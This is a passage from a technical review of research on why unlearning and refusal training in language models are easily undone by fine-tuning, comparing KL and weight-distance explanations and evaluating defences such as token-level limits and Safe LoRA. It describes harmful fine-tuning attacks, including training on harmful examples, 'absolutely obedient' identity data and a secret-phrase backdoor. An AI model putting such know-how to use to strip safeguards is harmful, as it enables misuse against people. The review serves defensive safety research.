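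In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) moved language models in a straight line from their original weights to their unlearned weights. The models behaved much as before for a large part of the way and then forgot abruptly, so equal distances in weight space can have very unequal effects. They also found a smooth curve between two models unlearned by RMU, along which forgetting and retention stayed about the same while a measure of privacy leakage swung from −100 to +100. Models in the same low-loss region can thus differ greatly in properties that the loss does not measure.

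In another of Cheng and Amiri's tests, averaging the weights of several unlearned models produced a model that was more resistant to relearning. They attribute this to a flatter loss around the averaged weights. Greater distance from the original model is an unlikely explanation, because the averaged model cannot be further from the original than the unlearned models are on average.

### Which weights moved

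Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that unlearning lasts when it changes the weights that matter for the forgotten material and spares the rest. Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), measures this without any fine-tuning. For the weight W_ij, which multiplies input j, let f_j and r_j be the typical size of that input on forgotten and on retained data. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weight's importance to each kind of data is

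F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j

R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

If D_ij is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The score is high when the changes are concentrated in weights that matter mainly for the forgotten data.

The reasoning behind the score is that the gradient for W_ij contains input j as a factor. If that input is inactive on retained data, fine-tuning on retained data hardly moves the weight, so a change made to it should survive. The argument is weaker if the fine-tuning data includes forgotten material, which activates those inputs again.

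Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the score under that harder condition. They used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for one pass over both the forgotten and the retained data, and measured how much more of the forgotten text they could extract afterwards. The table gives rank correlations with that increase, so a more negative number means a better predictor of resistance.

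| Models | Weight distance | Weight distance, own method excluded | FRAG | FRAG, own method excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both together | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

The combined figures come from 30 unlearned models, or 24 without those made by the group's own method. With 30 independent models, a correlation of −0.36 is about the weakest that a standard test would distinguish from zero. Many of these models share a method or a starting point, so they are not independent, and the evidence that weight distance predicts anything here is very weak. The correlations for FRAG are much stronger.

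Three of the methods, however, show the reverse of what FRAG should predict. GradDiff, RMU and NPO (negative preference optimisation) all change nearly all the weights slightly. Among these, RMU had the highest average FRAG and relearned the most in both models, while NPO had the lowest and relearned the least. Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely and is better at separating them from methods that change a few selected weights. But weight distance also separates those groups. The methods that change nearly all the weights moved them by less than 2 on average, and the selective methods by 80 or more. FRAG's advantage over distance may therefore come largely from differences between forget sets of different sizes, which the averages hide.

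A control experiment gives clearer evidence against distance as a predictor. Chen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which moved its weights by 404, compared with 443 for their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of hazardous cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original, so it had unlearned almost nothing and had almost nothing to relearn. If distance predicted robustness, the noisy model would be nearly as robust as the pruned one.

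Forget-Retain Pruning sets to zero a small share of the weights that matter most for the forgotten data. It resisted relearning best but reduced general ability. On TOFU, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 for general usefulness with the strongest version of the method and 0.49 with a milder one, compared with 0.60 for a model that never saw the forgotten data. Pruning lowered the Qwen model's MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, whereas RMU lowered it by less than a point. As with the image classifiers, some of the resistance could come from a general loss of ability.

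### Two questions about distance

The three main studies measure distances between different pairs of models and use them to predict different things.

| Study | Models compared | Outcome predicted | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Before and after learning a new task | Loss of old skills during that training | KL on the new task |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Before and after unlearning | Return of unlearned images in later training | Weight distance |
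| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Before and after unlearning | Return of unlearned text in later training | Which weights moved |

For refusal, the first row corresponds to the distance between the aligned model and the model after harmful fine-tuning. The KL account concerns the distance between the base model and the aligned model. A large KL between the aligned and fine-tuned models could reliably indicate that fine-tuning has damaged refusal, even if the KL from safety training did not help predict how quickly that damage would occur.

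Applied to safety training, the law from *RL's Razor* could explain why a model keeps the ability to help with harmful requests, but not how many steps it takes to bring that ability back. If refusing is the new task and helping with harmful requests is one of the old skills, safety training with a small KL would leave that skill largely intact. This is plausible, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning largely preserves a model's internal representations. However, the two students that copied the same oracle model relearned Korean at very different speeds, even though their outputs were nearly the same.

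The studies also tested different sets of predictors. Neither study of relearning tested KL, and the toy experiment did not include plain Euclidean weight distance. Siddiqui and colleagues and Chen and colleagues (2026) disagree more directly, because both used Euclidean distance to predict relearning. Their results are compatible if distance helps only among updates that actually removed something, and if a large update in the wrong weights mostly does harm.

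### Predicting the loss of refusal

None of these studies reports refusal separately. *Retaining by Doing* comes closest, because two of its five measures of forgetting are safety tests, but it compares KL only with the average of all five. No published study seems to compare KL and weight distance as predictors of how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning.

Such a study would have to choose its prompts carefully, because on harmful prompts a link between KL and lost refusals is automatic. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard inequality to bound forgetting by the KL on the old task's prompts. If we score a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0, the inequality gives

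fall in refusal rate ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned model over whole responses, averaged over harmful prompts. If it is 0.02 nats, the refusal rate cannot have fallen by more than ten percentage points. In the other direction, a fall from 99% to 50% requires a KL of at least 0.64 nats. It is therefore unsurprising that *DataShield* (2026) found very little KL on harmful prompts after fine-tuning on benign examples that it had rated as low-risk. The law in *RL's Razor* is more informative because it uses KL on the new task, where nothing guarantees a link with old skills.

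*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a rough parallel, for safety, to the oracle labels. It compares fine-tuning on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers made the model slightly safer after one pass and slightly less safe by the end, but the loss was far smaller than with the original answers. This fits the idea that safety loss depends on how far the data moves the model's outputs. But training on a model's own answers should also change its weights little, so the distance in either outputs or weights could explain the result.

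Two studies of refusal suggest that the direction of the weight change matters. Springer and colleagues used the Fisher matrix to find the directions that most affect safe responses, then measured how much of each update lay in them. With full fine-tuning on seven datasets, this overlap distinguished the datasets that damaged safety more from those that damaged it less. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during benign fine-tuning and found that safety fell as the weights drifted towards "danger directions". It used the same idea to predict which training examples are riskiest. These results are closer to the argument for FRAG than to the one for total distance, though they concern the damage done by a fine-tuning run, not how fragile an aligned model is beforehand.

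KL is a particularly poor predictor of safety loss when someone deliberately trains a model to be harmful. *HarmRLVR* (2025) reports that harmful reinforcement learning produced a more harmful model than harmful supervised fine-tuning did, with a much lower KL from the original. *Token Buncher* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning removed safety more completely while preserving more of the model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* would lead us to expect those abilities to survive. Refusal is lost because the training targets it directly, and the average KL can stay low even when the model's responses to harmful prompts change a lot.

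## How the weights move when safety is trained in and when it is lost

Studies of forgetting and relearning reduce a whole training run to one or two numbers, but other researchers have examined the weight changes directly. Their results help test two claims of the KL account, that a KL penalty keeps the weights close to where they started and that fine-tuning removes refusal by moving them back. So far, there is little evidence that the penalty affects the weights much. Small weight changes can remove refusal, but researchers disagree about why, and the weights do not seem to return along the path they took during safety training.

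### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 10⁻⁵. All the methods in the table learn from rewards or from judgements of responses, but only some include a KL penalty.

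| Method | KL penalty | Models | Share of weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 2 | 81.4% and 95.2% |
| KTO | Yes | 2 | 81.2% and 96.0% |
| PPO | Yes | 1 | 80.8% |
| GRPO | Yes | 2 | 68.5% and 86.0% |
| SimPO | No | 4 | 76.4% to 91.4% |
| PRIME | No | 1 | 77.0% |
| ORPO | No | 2 | 53.2% and 76.9% |

The ranges overlap, so most weights can stay unchanged even without a penalty. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the penalty directly by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct both with and without it, using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The share of weights that stayed the same was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

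The training text mattered far more. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% unchanged, even without a KL penalty. DPO has a KL penalty, yet it left only 7% to 8% unchanged when the training text was unlike what the model would have written.

A likely reason is that a model already predicts its own text well, so training on that text produces small gradients. Small gradients also keep the outputs from changing much. Similar outputs and similar weights may occur together in reinforcement learning because both result from training on the model's own text, rather than because a KL penalty enforces either.

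These results are evidence against the hypothesis, from the study of toxicity in GPT2-medium, that the KL term keeps individual weights from shifting far. They don't refute it, because the number of weights that move doesn't show how far they move. Many of the models in the table were also trained on maths or general helpfulness, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of training to refuse.

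### Changes too small to record

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the unchanged weights more simply, as a result of rounding. Their reinforcement learning runs, which had no KL penalty, also left many weights unchanged when they trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. When they repeated the training in 32-bit arithmetic, the models performed identically, but nearly every weight changed.

The bfloat16 format is coarse enough to explain this. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their own DPO runs, and with Adam each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. A weight of 0.02 would therefore need about 120 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. If the training program rounded the weight after every step, the weight would never change.

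Rounding may also partly explain why two DPO runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues see this overlap as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. But bfloat16 is finer for small numbers, so a small update is more likely to change a small weight in any run.

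The threshold of 10⁻⁵ misses smaller changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered it to 10⁻⁸, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one of the KTO models and from 80.8% to 52.5% in the PPO model. The weights counted as unchanged at 10⁻⁵ are therefore best understood as having moved very little.

Even if the counts are accurate, they are a poor guide to Euclidean distance. Moving a fifth of the weights by some amount gives a distance only about 2.2 times smaller than moving all of them by that amount. The GRPO comparison shows that the KL penalty hardly affects how many weights move far enough to be counted. A penalty could still shrink the smaller movements, but nobody seems to have measured this in 32-bit training.

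The more relevant comparison for the KL account is between a base model and the chat model its developers made from it. The counts for supervised fine-tuning include such a comparison for Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which is built on it. Supervised fine-tuning changed at least 85% of the weights, and DPO then changed 5% to 19%. So most of the weights that differ between the base and chat models changed during supervised fine-tuning, which usually has no KL penalty. Published Euclidean distances between released base and chat models are hard to find, although anyone with both sets of weights could calculate them.

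### Why benign training ought to be harmless

If safety training moves the weights only a little, an equally small change could undo it, but only in the right direction. In a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should almost never point in that direction.

Springer and colleagues make this precise with a simple model in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. If refusal depends on d directions out of n, then on average d/n of the update's squared length lies along them. With seven billion weights and 100 such directions, an update of length 10 moves the weights only about 0.001 along those directions. Under this model, benign fine-tuning should do almost no harm to safety, but in practice it often does a lot.

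The simple model assumes that updates are random and that the geometry stays fixed during training. Springer and colleagues drop both assumptions. What they call the Alignment Instability Condition describes an aligned model that looks safe to fine-tune but isn't:

- Refusal depends on a few steep directions, which are the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for safe responses.
- At the start, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g, has almost no component along those directions.
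- As the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions. The strength of this turning, γ, gives more weight to steeper directions.

After a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

−t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g

where ∇g is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The part proportional to t has almost no effect on refusal, so the part proportional to t² takes over. This is the source of the fourth-power law: the KL from the aligned model on safe responses is about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

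Springer and colleagues use this fourth-power law to explain how quickly safety collapses, but it better explains a delay followed by a sudden collapse. If the gradient points along the sensitive directions from the start, damage grows with t², which is faster at first. This is presumably what happens when someone trains on ten harmful examples, so the law does not cover the most striking cases of harmful fine-tuning.

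The proof also seems to have a gap. It relies on the quadratic approximation to KL, whose error is of order t³ and could outweigh a t⁴ term early in training. A direct expansion gives a fourth-power law if the initial gradient leaves the safe outputs unchanged to first order. But the law's coefficient also includes a term from the curvature of the outputs, which could partly cancel the term from the turning gradient. The claim that safety loss is inevitable under these conditions is therefore too strong.

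### Testing the geometry

To test their theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on seven datasets. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. Another model then scored responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
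|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples with gradients like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
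| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness, but Llama did not become more harmful when they trained it with LoRA on summaries or maths problems.

They then calculated an overlap score for each model, ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the weight change and F is the Fisher matrix for safe responses. They used a random projection to make the calculation manageable. Under the quadratic formula, the score is twice the KL between the aligned and fine-tuned models on safe responses. It therefore uses the weights to estimate the output distance that fine-tuning creates, not the distance between the aligned and base models.

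With full fine-tuning, the score separated the more harmful datasets from the benign ones, except for the 100 selected Alpaca examples, which did a lot of harm but scored about the same as the benign sets. This may be because the score grows with the square of the update's length, so it partly measures how far training moved the weights. Two of the three benign sets also had only 100 examples. Dividing the score by the squared length would show how much the update's direction adds beyond its length.

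The score did not clearly track harmfulness with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions, or that its effects depend more on how the gradient turns. The part of the theory that distinguishes it from a fixed local picture remains untested because γ was not measured.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The model is fine-tuned on narrow data and then goes back to training on pretraining data. At each step of this further training, the paper splits the rise in loss on the fine-tuned behaviour into a part due to the gradient and a part due to curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the earlier fine-tuning data contained less pretraining text. Further training could therefore erase the behaviour even when the gradients for the old and new data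 did not conflict. But this curvature makes each finite step more damaging, whereas in the theory of Springer and colleagues the path bends even when the steps are infinitely small. The experiment also did not test refusal.

### A small change with a large effect on refusal

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 further refusals, until no harmful request in their test succeeded. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the success rate of harmful requests rose to 59.6%. The fine-tuning made five passes over the examples in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the optimiser was Adam, no weight could have moved by much more than 25 times the learning rate, or 0.00125.

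These runs also damaged general ability. Without the additional refusal training, the Llama model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are better evidence that refusal is especially fragile, because its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% while the success rate of harmful requests rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. After fine-tuning on these, a model trained on 256 refusals complied with 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. With another selection method and a model trained on 10,000 refusals, the examples rated safest led to more compliance than random ones, 70.6% against 63.4%. These results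 fit the view of Springer and colleagues that a harmless initial direction offers limited protection, though even the least conflicting examples may still conflict somewhat with safety training.

The two groups' conclusions agree better than their Fisher measurements do. Both found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity of safe responses. But the theory of Springer and colleagues requires those directions to be steep at the aligned model, and Guo and colleagues found them flattened roughly a hundredfold there. During benign fine-tuning, steepness returned only near the output, and the middle layers became even flatter. In one weight matrix of the last layer, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

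Guo and colleagues argue that this renewed steepness makes refusal fragile. The steepness could also be a result of the model starting to comply, because their measure should rise automatically when that happens. Measuring both after each of the 25 steps would show whether steepness or compliance increased first.

They also copied internal activations between the models before and after benign fine-tuning. Replacing the last layer's activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the aligned model restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal over compliance. This result is close to guaranteed, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the last layer. A model given another model's final activations will therefore produce nearly the same next-token scores as that model, so the result is not strong evidence that the last layer is responsible.

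In recovery experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples were enough to bring the success rate of harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The longer run had 50 times as many steps, so it could have moved the weights up to 50 times further. If distance determined how hard it is to restore refusal, five times as many safety examples would probably not have been enough. However, Guo and colleagues did not measure the distances.

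### A pull back towards earlier training

Steep directions explain why a small change can have a large effect, but not why the effect so often resembles the model's earlier behaviour. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that this happens because long early training phases establish a model's dominant behaviour, and later phases such as safety training move the model only slightly away from it. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, then tends to move the model back.

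The test of this used internal activations rather than weights. It compared the direction in which the activations drifted during fine-tuning with a direction of reversion defined from the model's training history. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions.

Random directions are a weak baseline. Activations tend to vary along a limited number of directions, so even two unrelated kinds of training might produce drifts far more similar than chance. A better baseline would be the drift from some unrelated earlier training.

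Blocking movement along the reversion direction provides stronger evidence that this direction helps cause the early loss of safety. It reduced harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. But it also changed the cosine similarity from 0.65 to −0.21. Merely stopping the movement should have left the similarity near zero, so the intervention apparently pushed the activations the other way, and that push may account for part of the drop in harmfulness. Poppi and Lukas do not claim that this is the only direction relevant to safety.

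Their result seems to conflict with the finding of Yang and colleagues that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost exactly perpendicular to the direction of alignment. Both can be true because many different weight changes can produce the same change in activations, so a model's activations could return towards an earlier state while its weights move to a new one. The two studies also used different kinds of training data, so a proper comparison would measure weights and activations in the same runs.

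Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on ordinary instructions and compared each model's loss on individual examples before and after. The two losses had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99 for harmful content, and −0.47 to 0.86 for specialised data such as code and medical questions. The high correlation for harmful content is weaker support for their argument than it appears, because it would be exactly 1 if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by the same amount, even if the model no longer refused anything.

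### Rebound without a memory of the base model

Huang and colleagues explain reversion without any direction that points back to an earlier model. In their theory of supervised fine-tuning, the model's current outputs produce a rebound force and the training data produce a driving force. In the simplest version, which treats different tokens as unrelated, the rebound is

−p · C_safe + (1 − p) · C_unsafe

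where p is the probability of a safe response. C_safe is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities given that the response will be safe, and C_unsafe is the same sum for unsafe responses. Each sum equals 1 if the model always chooses the same token and is smaller if its choices vary.

Suppose p is 0.9 and C_unsafe is 0.1. If the model always refuses with the same words, C_safe is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If its refusals vary enough to make C_safe 0.2, the rebound is only −0.17. In the theory, this difference is why models that learned to refuse with a fixed sentence lose safety faster.

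A second force acts alongside the rebound. If the training data match what the model would already write, the two forces cancel exactly and nothing changes on average. This agrees with the finding that training on a model's own answers barely changes its weights.

The formula also predicts that a mostly unsafe model will rebound towards safety. Huang and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. After such training, a few steps on benign data removed most of the bad behaviour. In both the safety and misalignment experiments, models returned quickly to their starting level no matter how long the initial training had lasted. Huang and colleagues report no weight distances, but longer training presumably moved the weights further, which would mean that the speed of return did not depend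 much on weight distance.

Harmful training also left traces after it was reversed. Models that had become misaligned and then recovered through benign training became misaligned again faster than the first time.

The rebound formula and the training-history view make similar predictions in these experiments, because the starting model had always been pretrained at length and the later behaviour was always fairly narrow and trained only briefly. To separate them, researchers could train for equally long on two sets of refusals that differ only in variety, and check whether the activations drift towards the same earlier state. The formula also assumes that the interactions between training examples stay roughly stable, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs than for full-scale safety training.

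### Is there a separate safety direction?

Many attempts to protect refusal assume that it occupies its own set of directions in weight space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They took the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version and found the directions in which it was largest. They did the same for base models they had trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-trained models on maths problems or harmful answers.

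The maths update and the harmful update lay along the alignment directions to a similar extent. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions, it had a larger effect than a random part of the same size. The maths update improved maths more, and the harmful update made the model more harmful. The model therefore seems to be generally sensitive along these directions, whatever the training is for.

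Removing these directions did not selectively remove the harm either. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that was 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, but maths ability fell faster. They also compared the updates from useful, harmful and safety training, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

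This is a serious problem for any account in which a model loses its safety training by moving back along a single line in weight space. It matters less for Springer and colleagues, who define sensitive directions by their effect on safe responses, not by how alignment changed the weights. Moving the weights in one direction can strongly affect both refusal and maths, which would help explain why maths training damages refusal.

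The test may also be too coarse to find a very small safety subspace. The smallest set that Ponkshe and colleagues tried contained 1% of the directions in each weight matrix, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Guo and colleagues estimate that about eight directions matter for refusal. If those eight were among the 40, removing all 40 could easily damage other abilities. The blocking experiment by Poppi and Lukas reduced harm with few side effects by blocking a single direction, but it blocked that direction in activations, not weights, and ran for only 100 steps.

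### If the outputs were far apart

Most of these findings do not depend on the aligned model's outputs being close to the base model's. The Alignment Instability Condition refers only to the aligned model and the new training data, so it could hold at any distance from the base model. The rebound formula uses output probabilities, but only those of the current model, so it doesn't require closeness either.

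In reinforcement learning, small weight changes are more closely tied to small output changes, because both seem to come from training on the model's own text. If developers taught a model to refuse using text very unlike its own, we should expect both the outputs and the weights to change more.

The training-history view requires safety training to be a small displacement compared with pretraining, but "small" could mean that the training was brief, not that the outputs changed little. The model that unlearned Korean did so in only 100 steps, and its outputs changed a lot, though it lost a capability and did not learn to refuse.

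## Fine-tuning with limits on output change or weight change

Another way to compare outputs with weights is to limit how much one of them can change during fine-tuning and see whether the model stays safe. Several groups have done this, mostly to help companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Limits on output change have worked well while in force, but limits on weight change have a more mixed record. Even when a limit preserves safety, that doesn't show that output distance explains why safety training is so easily removed. To test that, researchers would need to lift the limit and measure how quickly safety disappears, which hardly anyone has done.

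### Holding the first tokens in place

On harmful requests, an aligned model differs from its base model mainly in the first few tokens of its answer. Qi and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tuned models while limiting how far the probabilities of those tokens could move. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the log-probability of every token in the training answers. Their objective multiplies the push on each token by a weight

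w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, it gets 48% of the normal push in first place, 2% in the next four places and 89% after that.

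The table shows the share of 330 harmful instructions that each model answered in a fully harmful way after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the share was below 2% for both models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, without and with the limit | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9%, 4.6% | 81.6%, 1.9% |
| Examples of a model that calls itself absolutely obedient | 79.5%, 8.1% | 83.6%, 9.1% |
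| Harmful answers after a secret phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9%, 10.9% | 82.3%, 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4%, 3.2% | 2.0%, 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4%, 3.2% | 2.8%, 2.4% |
| Maths problems | 3.3%, 2.0% | 2.9%, 1.7% |

The limit only modestly reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. Training on maths problems raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% without the limit and to 37.4% with it. Concentrating the limit on the early tokens was important. With β at 0.1 for every token, the harmful examples still produced an 86.2% success rate. With β at 2 for every token, that rate fell to 0.5%, but maths accuracy fell to 2.1%.

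The low rates for harmful examples are not very surprising, because harmful answers begin with tokens that are very unlikely under the aligned model, and the objective keeps the model from learning them. The experiment's more informative result is that a limit applied to 100 training examples carries over to a separate set of harmful requests. The attack was short, at most about 50 steps. Since w never reaches zero, a longer attack might succeed more often.

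The results for harmless data seem more informative, because the limit protects refusal even though it acts only on harmless prompts. However, the runs with the limit also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the ordinary runs did not. The warm-up alone cut Llama's rate from 23.4% to 3.8% on summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% on database queries, almost as much as the warm-up and limit together. On summaries, the limit without the warm-up barely changed the rate (23.1%).

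Most of the damage from harmless data happens in the first few steps, which is probably why the warm-up helps so much. In another run on summaries, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues explain that the aligned model is very likely to open harmless answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in these datasets leave such phrases out. The first updates are therefore large, and may also disrupt how refusals open.

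Against harmful examples, the warm-up alone did not help (89.4%), and the limit alone helped only partly (29.1%). The limit seems to need the warm-up because w starts at 1, so a large early step can break refusal before the limit has any effect. The table is good evidence that limiting output change protects refusal during fine-tuning on harmful examples, but weak evidence that it does so on harmless data.

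*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to constrain during fine-tuning by their identity rather than their position. It selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model.

A company can impose such limits on its customers' fine-tuning, but anyone who has the weights can train without them. Qi and colleagues did not then train their protected models without the limit, so their experiment doesn't show whether the limit made those models less fragile.

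### Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues comes closer to measuring fragility, because they changed the aligned model first and then fine-tuned it without any limit. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the answer already began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text, and the model had to switch to a refusal from there. To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on its own answers to harmless instructions.

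This training increased the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. It also made it much harder to get a harmful answer from the model by writing the start of the answer for it. When the first 40 tokens were harmful, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time, and the newly trained model did so 4.5% of the time.

Fine-tuning could still remove the new model's refusals, but less completely. After training on 100 harmful examples, the success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. It was 53.9% versus 79.5% for the examples about obedience, and 80.0% versus 90.9% for the secret phrase. Harmless data did little damage, with a success rate of 2.1% after training on summaries.

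The KL account predicts this result, since safety training was harder to undo in the model whose outputs were further from the base model's. But the recovery training also changed the weights and gave the model more practice at refusing. A fair control would be to train another copy on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals, then compare how fast the two copies lose their safety. The published figures are final success rates, so they don't show how many steps each model took to reach a given level of harm.

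### Filtering the weight change

On the weight side, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the weight change after fine-tuning has finished. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

V = W_aligned − W_base

They then project the fine-tuning update ΔW, learned with LoRA, onto the directions that V spans:

ΔW → V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW

They use the projected update only in layers where it differs enough from the original. They reason that V corresponds to a part of weight space related to safety, so an update that stays inside this part should leave the model safe.

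Projection worked well in tests of refusal. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had trained on 100 harmful examples, projection brought its average harmfulness score to 1.18 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. A faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, gave 1.055 and preserved general quality slightly better. Editing about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama-2, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

The method may not work for the reason Hsu and colleagues give. The weight matrices they edited in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square. If V is square and has an inverse, the projection formula simplifies to the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. If V has no inverse, the formula is undefined. The benefit they measured with this version presumably comes from rounding errors or an implementation detail.

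The faster version mostly shrinks the update. It multiplies the update by a different factor along each direction, and the average factor equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry in V. If a typical weight differs by 0.001 between the base and aligned models, the average factor is 0.001, so little of the update would remain, except perhaps along a few directions where V is unusually large. Safe LoRA may therefore protect refusal largely by cancelling the fine-tuning in the layers it edits. Deleting the update from the same layers would test this.

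Hsu and colleagues also built V from a different unaligned model, which they made by harmful fine-tuning, and got nearly the same results. We would expect this if the shrinking matters more than the exact directions. It also fits Ponkshe and colleagues' doubts about whether safety has its own subspace.

Even if Safe LoRA's projection worked as intended, it would not stop a model from returning to its base weights. An update that reversed safety training would be a multiple of −V, which the projection leaves unchanged because it lies inside the permitted space. Safe LoRA can only help if harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in a different direction, as Yang and colleagues found when they measured it.

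Other limits on weight change give very uneven results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several aligned models on maths problems, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Limit on weight change | Harmful requests that succeed | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Penalty for leaving the alignment direction (AsFT) | 5.3% | 19.7% |
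| Freezing neurons identified as important for safety (SN-Tune) | 27.2% | 39.0% |
| Freezing individual weights important for safety | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| The same after rotating the coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

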